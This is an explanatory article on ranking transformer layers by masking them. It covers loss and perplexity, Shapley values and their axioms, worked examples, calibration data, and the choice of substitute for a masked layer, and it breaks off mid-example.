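# Ranking neural network layers by masking them: loss change, Shapley values, costs and validity

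## Layers, masks and the Shapley value

Layer ranking by masking estimates how much each layer of a trained neural network contributes to the network's performance. The experimenter switches off one or more layers, runs the network on some text or images, and records how much worse it does. Doing this for many combinations of layers produces a table of results, and a rule then turns the table into one number per layer. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. Engineers use layer rankings to decide what to cut from a model that costs too much to run, and researchers use them to decide which layers to study first.

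### The residual stream

Most recent work of this kind is on large language models, nearly all of which are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Call that starting vector h_0. It then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it:

h_l = h_(l−1) + f_l(h_(l−1))

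Here h_l is the vector after layer l, and f_l is what layer l computes. The residual stream is the running vector at each token, to which every layer adds its output. After the last layer, a final component called the head converts this vector into a probability for every possible next token.

A transformer block has two parts, and the equation holds for each. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi, 2024) describes an attention layer that adds information from other tokens to the stream, followed by a feed-forward layer that takes the updated stream as input and adds its own output. An experimenter can therefore treat the whole block as one unit or each part as a separate unit.

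Skipping a layer replaces h_l = h_(l−1) + f_l(h_(l−1)) with h_l = h_(l−1). The next layer still receives a vector of the right size, containing everything the earlier layers added to it. Without the h_(l−1) term, the equation would be h_l = f_l(h_(l−1)), and removing f_l would break the only path from input to output.

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted layers from two kinds of image classifier. Deleting any one layer of a 15-layer VGG network, which doesn't add a layer's input to its output, reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting any one of the 54 modules in a residual network made no noticeable difference, except for the few modules that shrink the image. Veit and colleagues explained this by counting paths. A signal can go through a module's layers or around them, so n modules give 2^n paths from input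 to output, whereas VGG has only one. Deleting one module leaves half the paths. Even with ten modules deleted, 2^44 paths remained and the error rate stayed around 0.2.

But counting paths doesn't explain why layers differ so enormously in importance, because deleting any one layer removes exactly half of the paths. In language models, Zhang and colleagues found a few early layers whose removal reduces the model to random guessing, while removing most others does little harm. Later layers take the stream as input as well as adding to it, so deleting one layer changes the input to every layer after it. Veit and colleagues had expected deletion to break residual networks for this reason. Because of the addition, the network still produces an answer when a layer is skipped, but the quality of that answer has to be measured.

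### Loss, masks and coalitions

The usual measure is the loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that came next, and the loss is the mean of minus the natural logarithm of these probabilities. A model that gave the right token a probability of one in twenty every time would have a loss of ln 20, about 3.0. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this model's perplexity is 20, as if it were choosing among twenty equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. A rise of ln 2 (about 0.69) in the loss doubles the perplexity, whatever the starting loss.

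A mask is a choice of which layers to keep and which to remove or replace. In its simplest form it puts a switch m_l, equal to 1 or 0, in front of each layer's output:

h_l = h_(l−1) + m_l · f_l(h_(l−1))

Masking leaves the trained weights unchanged. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), who masked much smaller parts of image networks in *Neuron Shapley*, gave the practical reason that even light retraining for every mask would take far too much computation. A model with n layers has 2^n possible masks, or about 4.3 billion for 32 blocks.

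Write N for the set of all n layers. The set S of layers that a mask keeps is a coalition, a word from game theory. The value function v(S) is the performance of the model with only the layers in S, and it is convenient to make this minus the loss, so that higher means better. The loss increase from masking a set R is then

c(R) = v(N) − v(N without R)

which is simply the loss with R masked minus the loss of the intact model. When R contains one layer, c(R) is that layer's single-layer score, also known as its leave-one-out score.

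### Averaging over orders

*Advances in Value Theory* (Hart, 1990) defines a cooperative game as a finite set N of players and a function v that assigns a worth to every coalition S, with v(∅) = 0 for the empty coalition. The players can be layers. A model with every layer skipped still produces output, usually terrible, so its value isn't zero. Subtracting v(∅) from every v(S) makes it zero and changes nothing else, because what follows uses only differences in v.

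The players can't always divide v(N) by giving each one the amount the group would lose without them, because those amounts may not add up to v(N). *The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the example of a group that produces 1 if everyone takes part and 0 if anyone stays away. Removing any one member lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each member would be owed 1, but the group has only 1 to divide among them all.

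Shapley's answer was to average each player's marginal contribution, the change in value when that player joins, over all the coalitions the player could join:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. If the players join one at a time in random order, the weight is the probability that exactly the members of S join before i. The members of S can join in |S|! different orders and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! different orders, so this happens in |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of the n! possible orders. The Shapley value is therefore player i's average contribution on joining, taken over all n! orders.

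Two layers are enough to do by hand. Suppose masking gives these (invented) losses:

| Layers kept | Loss | v(S) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | −10 | about 22,000 |
| Layer 1 only | 4 | −4 | about 55 |
| Layer 2 only | 5 | −5 | about 148 |
| Both | 3 | −3 | about 20 |

If layer 1 is added first, it lowers the loss from 10 to 4, a contribution of 6, and layer 2 then contributes 1. If layer 2 is added first, it contributes 5, and layer 1 then contributes 2. Averaging over the two orders gives layer 1 a Shapley value of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and layer 2 a value of (5 + 1)/2 = 3. These sum to 7, the full drop in loss from 10 to 3. The single-layer masking scores, 2 and 1, sum to only 3 because each layer can do much of what the other does, and masking one at a time never removes both.

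The losses from removing each member can also add up to more than the total. Jackson and colleagues give the example of two business partners who earn 1 and 2 alone and 4 together. Their Shapley values are 1.5 and 2.5, which add up to 4. Earnings fall by 2 if the first partner leaves and by 3 if the second leaves, and these losses add up to 5.

In both cases the two methods rank the players in the same order. This is always true with two players, because the difference between their Shapley values equals the difference between their leave-one-out scores. With three or more players, the two methods can produce different orders.

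Ghorbani and Zou write the formula as an average of a part's marginal contributions within each coalition size, followed by an average across sizes, so every size gets equal weight. In a 32-layer model, the single-layer score comes from removing a layer while all 31 others are present, and this comparison gets 1/32 of the weight. Half of the weight falls on coalitions that keep at most 15 of the other 31 layers. These models are badly damaged, which can cause many of the problems with Shapley values for layers.

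### The four axioms

The argument for using this average rather than another is a uniqueness theorem, which shows that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the four conditions Hart lists as standard.

The first property is efficiency, which means that the players' values add up to the worth of the full group. For layers, the values sum to v(N) − v(∅), the difference in v between the intact model and one with every layer masked, so we can read each value as a share of that total.

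Symmetry requires equal values for players who contribute equally to every coalition. Two layers therefore get the same score if they lower the loss by the same amount, whichever other layers are present. Two layers with identical weights at different depths may well not meet this condition, because it depends on their effect on the loss.

A null player, one who changes nothing in any coalition, receives a Shapley value of zero. A layer is a null player only if masking it makes no difference in the intact model or in any model with other layers masked. Few layers of a real model are likely to meet this condition exactly.

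Additivity means that when a game is the sum of two games, each player's value is the sum of that player's values in the two. Hart notes that "average" can replace "sum", which is more useful for layers because a layer's Shapley value on a body of text is then the mean of its values on equal-sized halves. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of hospitals that may not share patient data. Each could compute the contributions on its own cases and pass on only the results for pooling. This averaging works for loss but not for perplexity, since the perplexity of a whole text is not the average of the perplexities of its halves.

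The axioms can determine Shapley values without the formula. In a three-layer example, layers 1 and 2 are duplicates. Having at least one of them lowers the loss by 6, and having the second as well adds nothing. Layer 3 lowers the loss by 1 regardless of the others. This game is the sum of two games, one for the duplicates and one for layer 3. In the first, layer 3 is a null player and layers 1 and 2 are symmetric, so they get 3 each. In the second, layer 3 gets the whole 1. The Shapley values are therefore 3, 3 and 1. The single-layer scores are 0, 0 and 1, which rank layer 3 first instead of last. Deleting layers 1 and 2 together because each scores 0 would raise the loss by 6.

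Other sets of conditions lead to the same rule. Sobolev's *Shapley value* gives Shapley's original list as three conditions, with the null-player condition folded into efficiency. Hart also reports a 1985 result by Young, which replaces additivity and the null-player condition with the requirement that a player's value depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this requirement again leaves only the Shapley value. The rule is therefore hard to avoid for anyone who wants scores that add up and depend on what each layer adds.

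The axioms determine how to divide the credit once a game is defined, but the analyst still has to define the game. Ghorbani and Zou treat the performance measure as a black box that takes in any network and returns a score, which might be accuracy, loss, or the disparity in errors between groups of people. To remove part of an image network, they hold its output at its average over a set of images, though they could have set it to zero. Each choice of measure and removal method defines a different v and so a different set of Shapley values. All of these sets satisfy the axioms, so the axioms can't settle a dispute between two analysts who masked their layers differently.

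### From joint ventures to layers

Shapley's 1953 paper, "A value for n-person games", was about what a player could expect from taking part in a game. In a 1954 paper, Shapley and Martin Shubik applied the value to voting. Roth reprints both papers in *The Shapley Value*.

The idea of applying Shapley values to networks came from neuroscience, where researchers had long inferred what a brain region does from what an animal or patient can no longer do without it. Most such studies damage one site at a time, but *Causal localization of neural function* argues that single lesions reveal little about elements that interact. The two-layer table above shows the same problem. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) proposed multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which computes each element's Shapley value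 from data on many combinations of lesions. They tried it on a model of a neural system and on data from experiments that switch brain regions off reversibly. *Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis*, from the same year, used it to study spatial attention in cats.

Ghorbani and Zou applied the idea to large image classifiers in 2020, using a sampling method designed to find the highest-scoring parts quickly. Their players were the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, small units that each detect one kind of pattern. Masking the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut the network's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and masking the top twenty cut it to 8%. Masking twenty random filters did not change the accuracy. This is decent evidence that the scores identify filters that the network's accuracy depends on, at least at the top of the ranking. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues used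 the attention and feed-forward layers of language models as the players and estimated their Shapley values from a small fraction of the possible masks.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, released a software package for the 2004 method; Claus Hilgetag is an author of both papers. They applied the method to small networks that read handwritten digits, a network that generates pictures of faces, and Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with about 47 billion parameters. Their main addition was to measure a unit's contribution to each part of the output separately. For the face generator, they treated each pixel as a separate game, so a unit's contributions form a map the size of the picture. In the digit networks, they found that regularisation, a training penalty on large weights, concentrates contributions in a few units.

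For Mixtral, Dixit and colleagues treated each expert as a player. Each of the model's 32 blocks has eight experts, which are parallel feed-forward networks in place of the usual one, and each token passes through only some of them. This makes 256 players and about 10^77 coalitions. They sampled only 1,000 random orders, but the computation still took just under nine days on a single A100, a data-centre chip. A thousand orders of 256 experts require at most 256,000 masked models, or roughly three seconds per model. They found that some experts matter specifically for particular languages. These results don't carry over directly to removing whole layers, because an expert is smaller than a layer and masking one leaves seven others in its block. As Dixit and colleagues acknowledge, the method identifies what a unit contributes but doesn't explain how it does so.

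## Choosing the layers, the loss and the data

An analyst defines the game by deciding which units to switch on and off, what to record for each masked model, and which text or questions to run it on. Changing any of these decisions can change how the layers rank, even if the model's weights stay the same.

### Blocks, half-blocks and groups

The player is usually a whole transformer block, so a 32-block model has 4.3 billion masks. Splitting each block into its attention and feed-forward layers gives 64 players and about 1.8 × 10^19 masks, while pairing neighbouring blocks gives 16 players and 65,536 masks. If each masked model took one second to test, testing every mask would take 18 hours for the 16 pairs and 136 years for the 32 blocks. For this reason, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with two-layer groups in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*. Small models may not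 need grouping. In *TACTICL*, Koshil, Feurer and Eggensperger (2026) tested all 4,096 masks of a 12-layer model that makes predictions from tables. Single-layer scores need only one run per unit, so splitting the blocks only raises the number of runs from 32 to 64.

Scoring units smaller than a block shows where in the block the contribution comes from. When Zhang and colleagues scored the 64 attention and feed-forward layers of Llama 3 8B, the top three were the attention and feed-forward layers of the first block and the feed-forward layer of the second. They accounted for 29% of the total. A ranking of whole blocks would probably also have put the second block near the top, but it couldn't have shown which of its two layers was responsible.

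Splitting blocks also helps modestly with pruning, the permanent removal of parts of a model to reduce the computation it needs. Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *BlockPruner*, masked each attention and feed-forward layer in turn, deleted the one whose absence left the lowest perplexity, and repeated this until they had removed about a quarter of the model. Deleting whole blocks instead lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks in all six models they tried, by 0.6% to 3.8% of its value.

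In both experiments with Llama 2 models, Zhong and colleagues found that deleting only attention layers did less damage than deleting only feed-forward layers, until they had pruned about 17% of the model. Beyond that, accuracy fell sharply. Siddiqui, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *A deeper look at depth pruning of LLMs*, removed up to a third of the attention layers of Mistral 7B without lowering its accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They chose those layers with a similarity score that takes little compute, not with Shapley values. Feed-forward layers hold most of a transformer's parameters, so an analyst who wants to save memory should compare scores per parameter, not just per layer.

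Grouping reduces the number of runs but hides differences within each group. It also fixes the group boundaries in advance, so if blocks 1 and 2 form one group and blocks 3 and 4 another, no mask can remove just blocks 2 and 3.

Grouping can even reorder layers outside the groups. Suppose layers 1, 2 and 3 lower the loss by 6 if all three are present and do nothing otherwise, while layer 4 always lowers it by 2.5. By symmetry the first three layers get 2 each, so layer 4 ranks first. If layers 1 and 2 are treated as a single player, the 6 is split between two players instead of three. Layer 3 then gets 3 and overtakes layer 4, although neither layer has changed. A layer's Shapley value therefore depends on the list of players, and rankings made at different granularities aren't directly comparable.

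### Loss and perplexity

Papers use different value functions. Siddiqui and colleagues compute Shapley values from the mean loss, as does *All for 1-Bit* (2026), which presents a method for storing each weight of a language model in about one bit. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1/perplexity. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) divides the original model's perplexity by the masked model's. Zhang and colleagues use accuracy on question sets.

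The first three are functions of the same measured loss. Perplexity is e^loss, so 1/perplexity is e^(−loss), which is also the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens. Ding and colleagues' ratio is e^(−c(R)), where c(R) is the loss increase. It equals 1/perplexity multiplied by the intact model's perplexity, which is constant. Exact Shapley values for 1/perplexity and for the ratio therefore differ only by that constant factor and give the same ranking.

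The negative loss behaves very differently. The table shows how much each value function falls when the loss rises by half a nat (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), first in a healthy model and then in a broken one. The original model's loss is 2.5.

| Value function | Fall when loss goes from 2.5 to 3.0 | Fall when loss goes from 8.0 to 8.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the loss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
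| 1/perplexity | 0.0323 | 0.00013 |
| Original ÷ masked perplexity | 0.393 | 0.0016 |

The two rises count equally when measured in loss. In 1/perplexity, and in the ratio, the first rise counts e^5.5, or about 245, times as much as the second. Raw perplexity has the opposite bias. It goes up by 8 in the first case and by more than 1,900 in the second, so the damage to the broken model counts about 245 times as much as the damage in the first case.

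None of this affects single-layer scores. If masking layer A leaves a higher loss than masking layer B, it also leaves a higher perplexity and a lower 1/perplexity, so the order is the same. A Shapley value adds up differences from many masks, and stretching some differences more than others can change which sum is larger. Three layers are enough to show it. For layers A, B and C the Shapley formula gives

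φ_A − φ_B = ½ [v(A) − v(B)] + ½ [v(A, C) − v(B, C)]

so only four masks decide which of A and B ranks higher. Here are some invented losses for them:

| Layers kept | Loss | 1/perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 9.0 | 0.0001 |
| B only | 8.0 | 0.0003 |
| A and C | 3.0 | 0.0498 |
| B and C | 3.5 | 0.0302 |

If the value is minus the loss, the difference is ½(−1) + ½(0.5) = −0.25, so B ranks above A. If the value is 1/perplexity, the difference is about +0.0097, so A ranks above B. The ranking changes because layer A matters more in a nearly complete model and layer B matters more in one with almost every layer masked, and the value function determines how much weight each case gets.

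The trade-off matters because masked models can get extremely bad. A model that spread its probability evenly over 128,000 possible tokens would have a loss of 11.8, and one that gave the correct tokens even less probability would have a higher loss, with no upper limit. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026), cutting nine blocks from Qwen3 8B in one case raised its perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 9.7 to about 54,800, which is a rise of 8.6 nats in loss. If adding a layer lowers the loss by 8.6 in one coalition, that counts as much toward the layer's score as lowering it by 0.1 in 86 other coalitions of the same size. The score can then depend mostly on a few models that nobody would use.

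With 1/perplexity, which always lies between 0 and 1, the broken models contribute almost nothing. If all the models that keep fewer than half of their layers are broken, their marginal contributions will be close to zero even though they carry half of the Shapley weight, and the ranking will depend on the lightly masked models. That suits an engineer who plans to remove a few layers. It is less suitable for dividing the whole improvement from an empty model to an intact one among the layers, because a fall in perplexity from 50,000 to 500 raises 1/perplexity by only about 0.002.

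An analyst who stores the loss of every masked model can compute the ranking both ways without running any model again. If the two rankings agree, the choice makes little difference.

### Accuracy

Accuracy is closer to what most users care about, but it has a floor. A model that guesses on four-option questions will get about 25%, and damaging it further usually doesn't lower its score. Zhang and colleagues observed that once they had removed many layers, adding one back barely changed accuracy, because the model was guessing with or without it. They used this to justify testing only lightly masked models, arguing that leaving out these near-zero contributions inflates the scores but preserves their order. The argument depends on accuracy having flattened out, and the loss with and without the layer could still differ by several nats.

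A broken model can score above or below chance. BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions, so guessing should give 50%, but in Kim and colleagues' results one pruned model scores 62.17% and another 37.83%. These add up to exactly 100, which suggests that one model answered "yes" to everything and the other "no". Su and colleagues found that pruning moved BoolQ accuracy by 20 points or more independently of other tasks, and they left it out of their average. A layer could get a large Shapley value on such a test merely by switching a broken model from one constant answer to the other.

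Accuracy is also coarser than the loss, because it changes only when the model's preferred answer changes, while the loss changes with every shift in probability. With 5,000 questions, Su and colleagues put one standard error of their average accuracy at about 0.7 points, and the effect of many single layers may well be smaller than that. One compromise, which Su and colleagues use when they select layers for a task, is to measure the loss on the correct answer among the listed options. This still measures performance on the questions, but it also uses the probabilities.

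Two cut-down versions of a model can differ greatly in loss on text but have similar accuracy on questions. The Qwen3 model with a perplexity of 54,800 had lost nearly all ability to predict ordinary text, yet it averaged 53.3% on six question sets, where guessing would give about 38%. Kim and colleagues also cut nine blocks from the same model by a method that kept its WikiText perplexity down to 24.8, and that version averaged 54.7%.

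The scoring method affects which layers seem important, even when the questions stay the same. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and tested both models on MMLU. When they compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed options, removing the earliest layers caused most of the performance loss, and later layers seemed expendable. When they made the model write out its answer, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops. Writing an answer takes many tokens, each dependent on the previous ones, so small errors have more chances to spread.

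The same contrast appears between kinds of task. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models kept over 80% of their accuracy on classification benchmarks after losing 20–25% of their layers. Those results didn't carry over consistently to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps to solve. Siddiqui and colleagues saw GSM8K scores drop after removing a single block. A ranking based on multiple-choice probabilities is therefore poor evidence about which layers a model needs for writing or reasoning at length.

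### The model with no layers

Shapley values sum to v(N) − v(∅), so the analyst needs v(∅), the model's performance with every layer masked, which means the starting vectors pass straight to the head. Measuring v(∅) takes one run, but Sun and colleagues assume that it is zero for both accuracy and 1/perplexity, reasoning that a model without layers can't function normally.

Assuming that the empty model (every layer masked) scores zero is nearly harmless for 1/perplexity, since a perplexity of 50,000 gives a value of 0.00002. The assumption matters more for accuracy. If a 32-layer model scores 65% on four-option questions and the empty model scores 25% by guessing, the layers' Shapley values should sum to 40 percentage points, but they sum to 65 if the analyst assumes zero.

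The formula for each layer contains v(∅) once, with weight 1/n, so an error in it shifts every Shapley value by the same amount. Here each layer gains 25/32, or about 0.8 points. The ranking stays the same, but the layers' shares of the total change. A layer whose correct value is 4 of the 40 points (10%) would appear to have 4.8 of 65 (about 7%). A layer that does nothing gets 0.8 points instead of zero, which violates the null-player condition.

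When the value is minus the loss, setting the empty model's value to zero would be absurd, because a loss of zero means perfect prediction. If the empty model's true loss were 11, this mistake would lower every layer's score by 11/32, or 0.34 nats, and could easily turn small positive scores negative. The loss of an empty model has no sensible default, so anyone who reports shares of the total has to measure it. Some approximations avoid the problem by never masking more than a few layers. Sun and colleagues' own estimate does this, so their assumption doesn't affect its scores, but scores from such approximations need not add up to the total.

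### Text and tasks

The remaining choice is the calibration data, the text or examples used to evaluate each masked model. Siddiqui and colleagues gave early evidence that this choice matters, especially for Shapley values. They scored whole blocks of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B by their effect on the loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Removing the blocks with the lowest Shapley values kept the loss on web text lower than using other scores did, but it drastically reduced accuracy on MMLU. The Shapley values selected blocks in the first half of the network for removal. The other scores, which measure how much a block changes the residual stream, selected blocks in the second half and preserved MMLU accuracy better.

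They then computed Shapley values directly from errors on MMLU, and the blocks chosen this way beat those chosen by the other scores on MMLU. This result is an upper bound, because they chose the blocks using the same questions they tested on. Still, both sets of values came from the same models and the same formula, yet favoured different blocks. Siddiqui and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which improving one task can make another worse. Koshil and colleagues also report that exact Shapley values for their table model vary greatly between datasets.

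Kim and colleagues asked how much the data and objective matter compared with the method of searching for layers to remove. They removed seven or nine blocks from each of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, using models with about 8 billion parameters. They tried seven search algorithms, ranging from deleting the blocks with the lowest single-layer scores to Bayesian optimisation over 200 trials. They ran each algorithm once with perplexity on C4, a large collection of web text, as its target, and once with a measure of how strongly the model preferred right answers to wrong ones on commonsense questions.

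When the target was perplexity, the algorithms removed runs of neighbouring blocks in the middle and later parts of the network, while their choices with the question-based target were more scattered. With perplexity, the sets of seven blocks chosen by two algorithms typically had five or six in common on the Llama models, but only three or four on Qwen3. An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models*, concluded that "a universal layer ranking may not exist".

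The evidence for this is good for perplexity. Changing the target changed perplexity by a factor of ten to a thousand or more, while changing the algorithm usually made less than a tenfold difference. The evidence is much weaker for accuracy, where changing the target made a difference of at most 5.8 points and changing the algorithm up to 7.5. Choosing blocks on questions didn't guarantee better answers. With seven blocks removed by single-layer score, Llama 3.1 did better when the target was the questions (62.5% against 59.3%), but Qwen3 did better when it was web text (58.9% against 55.4%). Kim and colleagues used a single random seed throughout. They also changed the objective and the data together, so their results can't show which of the two was responsible.

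Su and colleagues found a much larger effect on accuracy. They removed layers greedily, each time taking out the one whose removal did the least harm, and fitted a linear map to repair each gap. The table shows how accuracy on MMLU, after they removed about a quarter of the layers, depended on what they used to choose them. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Layers removed | Intact | Chosen on WikiText | Chosen on five other question sets | Chosen on MMLU questions |
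|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 of 32 | 68.4% | 27.0% | 48.4% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10 of 40 | 80.8% | 24.7% | 37.5% | 75.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8 of 34 | 60.6% | 25.4% | 36.3% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7 of 28 | 63.5% | 25.1% | 26.7% | 31.3% |

Choosing layers with WikiText lowered Llama's score almost to the level of guessing, while choosing them with MMLU questions lowered it by less than one point. The 285 selection questions were separate from the test questions, which avoids the weakness in Siddiqui and colleagues' comparison. All the repairs were fitted on WikiText, so only the choice of layers differed. The damaged Llama and Qwen3-14B models still put most of their probability on the four answer letters, so their errors weren't just a failure to follow the format. Su and colleagues trace the difference to middle layers that have little effect on WikiText perplexity but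 are important for MMLU.

This result shows that the layers that matter least for one purpose may be the ones that matter most for another. It doesn't show how far Shapley values would move on these models, because the layers were chosen by greedy selection with repair. The right layers in Llama could also be found without MMLU questions. ShortGPT, an older method that deletes the layers whose output is most similar to their input, removed deep layers and kept 67.1%. The models chosen for MMLU did better on it, but their WikiText perplexity was 1.7 to 4.9 times that of the models chosen on WikiText.

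Changing the text alone seems to matter less than changing from text to questions. Zhong and colleagues kept perplexity as their measure and replaced WikiText with Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. The pruned Llama 2 7B models then did clearly better on question sets, perhaps because Alpaca resembles those sets more than WikiText does. Su and colleagues also kept the ordinary loss but replaced WikiText with conversations on Llama and Gemma, and average accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points. Measuring how much the data and the objective each contribute would require varying them separately on the same models.

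### How much data

Researchers often calibrate on little text because every masked model has to process all of it. Zhong and colleagues saw no significant improvement beyond 256 samples. Su and colleagues used 16 sequences of 256 tokens, or about 4,000 tokens. In 13 of 17 settings, the best set of layers to remove on those sequences was also the best on separate test sequences. When they resampled the calibration text for two of the models, agreement rose to 100% at 64 sequences, so the mismatches there came from having too little text.

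Finding the best set of layers to remove is easier than putting every layer in the right order. Ding and colleagues calibrated their pruning on ten samples from BookCorpus, a collection of books. In a test on the same collection, removing the least important layer gave a perplexity of 14.9845, and removing the second least important gave 14.9915. The losses differ by less than 0.0005 nats, so a different handful of passages could easily reverse the order of these two layers.

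## Choosing what replaces a masked layer

Every mask replaces the layer's output with something else. Even skipping a layer is the same as having it add a vector of zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, because there is no reason to expect it to be a component's neutral state. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that a transformer has no null value for a component's output. A loss increase therefore measures how much worse the model does with the substitute than with the layer. A layer can score high because it computes something useful or because its substitute disrupts the layers after it.

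### Five substitutes

If f_l(x) is the output of layer l on input x, the common substitutes give the following.

| Substitute | Residual stream after the masked layer |
|---|---|
| Nothing (skip) | h_l = h_(l−1) |
| Mean output | h_l = h_(l−1) + μ_l, where μ_l is the average of f_l(x) over a body of data |
| Output on another input (resampling) | h_l = h_(l−1) + f_l(x′), where x′ is a randomly chosen input |
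| Best constant (optimal ablation) | h_l = h_(l−1) + a*, where a* is the fixed vector that minimises the loss |
| Fitted linear map | h_l = h_(l−1) + W h_(l−1) + b, where W is a fitted matrix and b a fitted vector |

Skipping needs no preparation and makes the model faster to run.

The mean depends on the data used to compute it. A mean taken over mathematics problems includes whatever the layer adds to every mathematics problem, so the layer's score does not count that contribution. The choice between one mean for all token positions and a separate mean for each also matters. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, averaged over 20,000 prompts separately at each position, which makes sense when the prompts follow a template but makes little sense for ordinary text.

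Resampling gives the later layers a vector that the masked layer produced for a different text. For some tasks, the experimenter can instead write a matched prompt that changes only the words that matter to the task, such as the names in a sentence, and use the layer's output on that prompt. Li and Janson call this counterfactual ablation. It disturbs the model less than resampling does, but the experimenter has to write pairs for each task, and many kinds of text have no obvious matching prompt.

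Optimal ablation is Li and Janson's own proposal. They choose the constant

a* = the a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over inputs x

where M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x, a) is its prediction when the masked component always outputs a, and L measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Their score therefore measures departure from the intact model's predictions, while c(R) measures the loss on the actual next token. An analyst who uses c(R) can minimise the ordinary loss instead. There is no formula for a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that each lower the loss.

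The constant a* is chosen to give the lowest score, so no substitute that ignores the input can score lower. Any such substitute is either a constant, as in skipping the layer or using its mean output, or a random draw from a set of constants, as in resampling. The score for a random draw is an average over constants, so it can't be lower than the score for a* either.

A linear map uses the input, so it can beat a*. Replacing a layer with one measures how much of the layer's work a linear function of the incoming stream can't reproduce. *ReplaceMe* (2025) uses one map to replace a run of deleted blocks. It applies the map to the feed-forward output of the last block before the gap, and fits it so that the resulting stream is close to what the deleted blocks produced. The map merges into that block's existing weights, so the shortened model needs no new parameters. Siddiqui and colleagues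 replaced each missing block with its own low-rank adapter, which is a smaller map.

### A layer that adds the same vector every time

A small invented model shows how much the substitute can matter. It predicts which of two tokens, A or B, comes next. Its inputs come in two equally common kinds. A is correct 98.2% of the time on the first kind and 88.1% on the second, so the log-odds of A, ln(P(A)/P(B)), should be 4 on the first and 2 on the second.

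The model has two layers that add to the log-odds, starting from zero. The constant layer adds 3 on every input. The varying layer adds 1 on the first kind of input and −1 on the second. Together they give exactly the right probabilities, with a loss of 0.228. Masking one layer at a time raises the loss by these amounts:

| Substitute | Constant layer | Varying layer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (skip) | 0.535 | 0.027 |
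| Mean output | 0 | 0.027 |
| Output on another input | 0 | 0.051 |
| Best constant | 0 | 0.022 |

Skipping the constant layer leaves log-odds of 1 and −1, so the model now predicts B on the second kind of input, where B is right only 12% of the time. Replacing the layer with its mean changes nothing, because the layer always adds 3. The constant layer ranks first by a wide margin when layers are skipped and last under every other replacement.

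The varying layer's output has a mean of zero, so skipping the layer is the same as replacing its output with the mean. Resampling does nearly twice the damage because half the draws come from the wrong kind of input and have the wrong sign. The best constant is about −0.39, which reduces confidence on the first kind of input but leads to fewer confident mistakes on the second. If the stream entering the varying layer already contained a number that was +1 or −1 depending on the kind of input, a linear map could copy it, and this layer would score zero as well.

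The choice of substitute can change the sign of a Shapley value. When masked layers are skipped, the varying layer has a Shapley value of −0.021 and the constant layer has 0.487. Without the constant layer, adding the varying layer makes B the more likely prediction on half the inputs, which raises the loss from 0.693 to 0.763. Mean replacement always keeps the constant of 3, so the varying layer's value becomes 0.027 and the constant layer's becomes zero. The total loss reduction divided between the layers also falls, from 0.465 to 0.027, because a model with every layer replaced by its mean still predicts A most of the time.

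Any layer's output can be split into its mean and its variation around the mean. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split to explain why replacing the output with zero tests a different kind of importance than replacing it with the mean. Zero removes both parts, while the mean removes only the variation.

Large models depend on some near-constant activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a few numbers in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest and vary little relative to their size. It tests setting these numbers to zero and, separately, to their averages, and concludes that they act as fixed biases the model needs. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), which tests the claim on other models, notes that the original evidence came mainly from LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. A layer that writes such numbers could look indispensable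 when skipped, even if its output carries almost no information about the text.

### Damage from the substitute

In a real transformer, the substitute also changes the input to every later layer. Suppose the stream has two numbers. The earlier layers have produced (0, 5), and the layer to be masked adds (12, 0), so the stream becomes (12, 5), a vector of length 13. Before the stream enters the next layer, a normalisation step rescales it to a standard size. Dividing by the length gives (0.92, 0.38).

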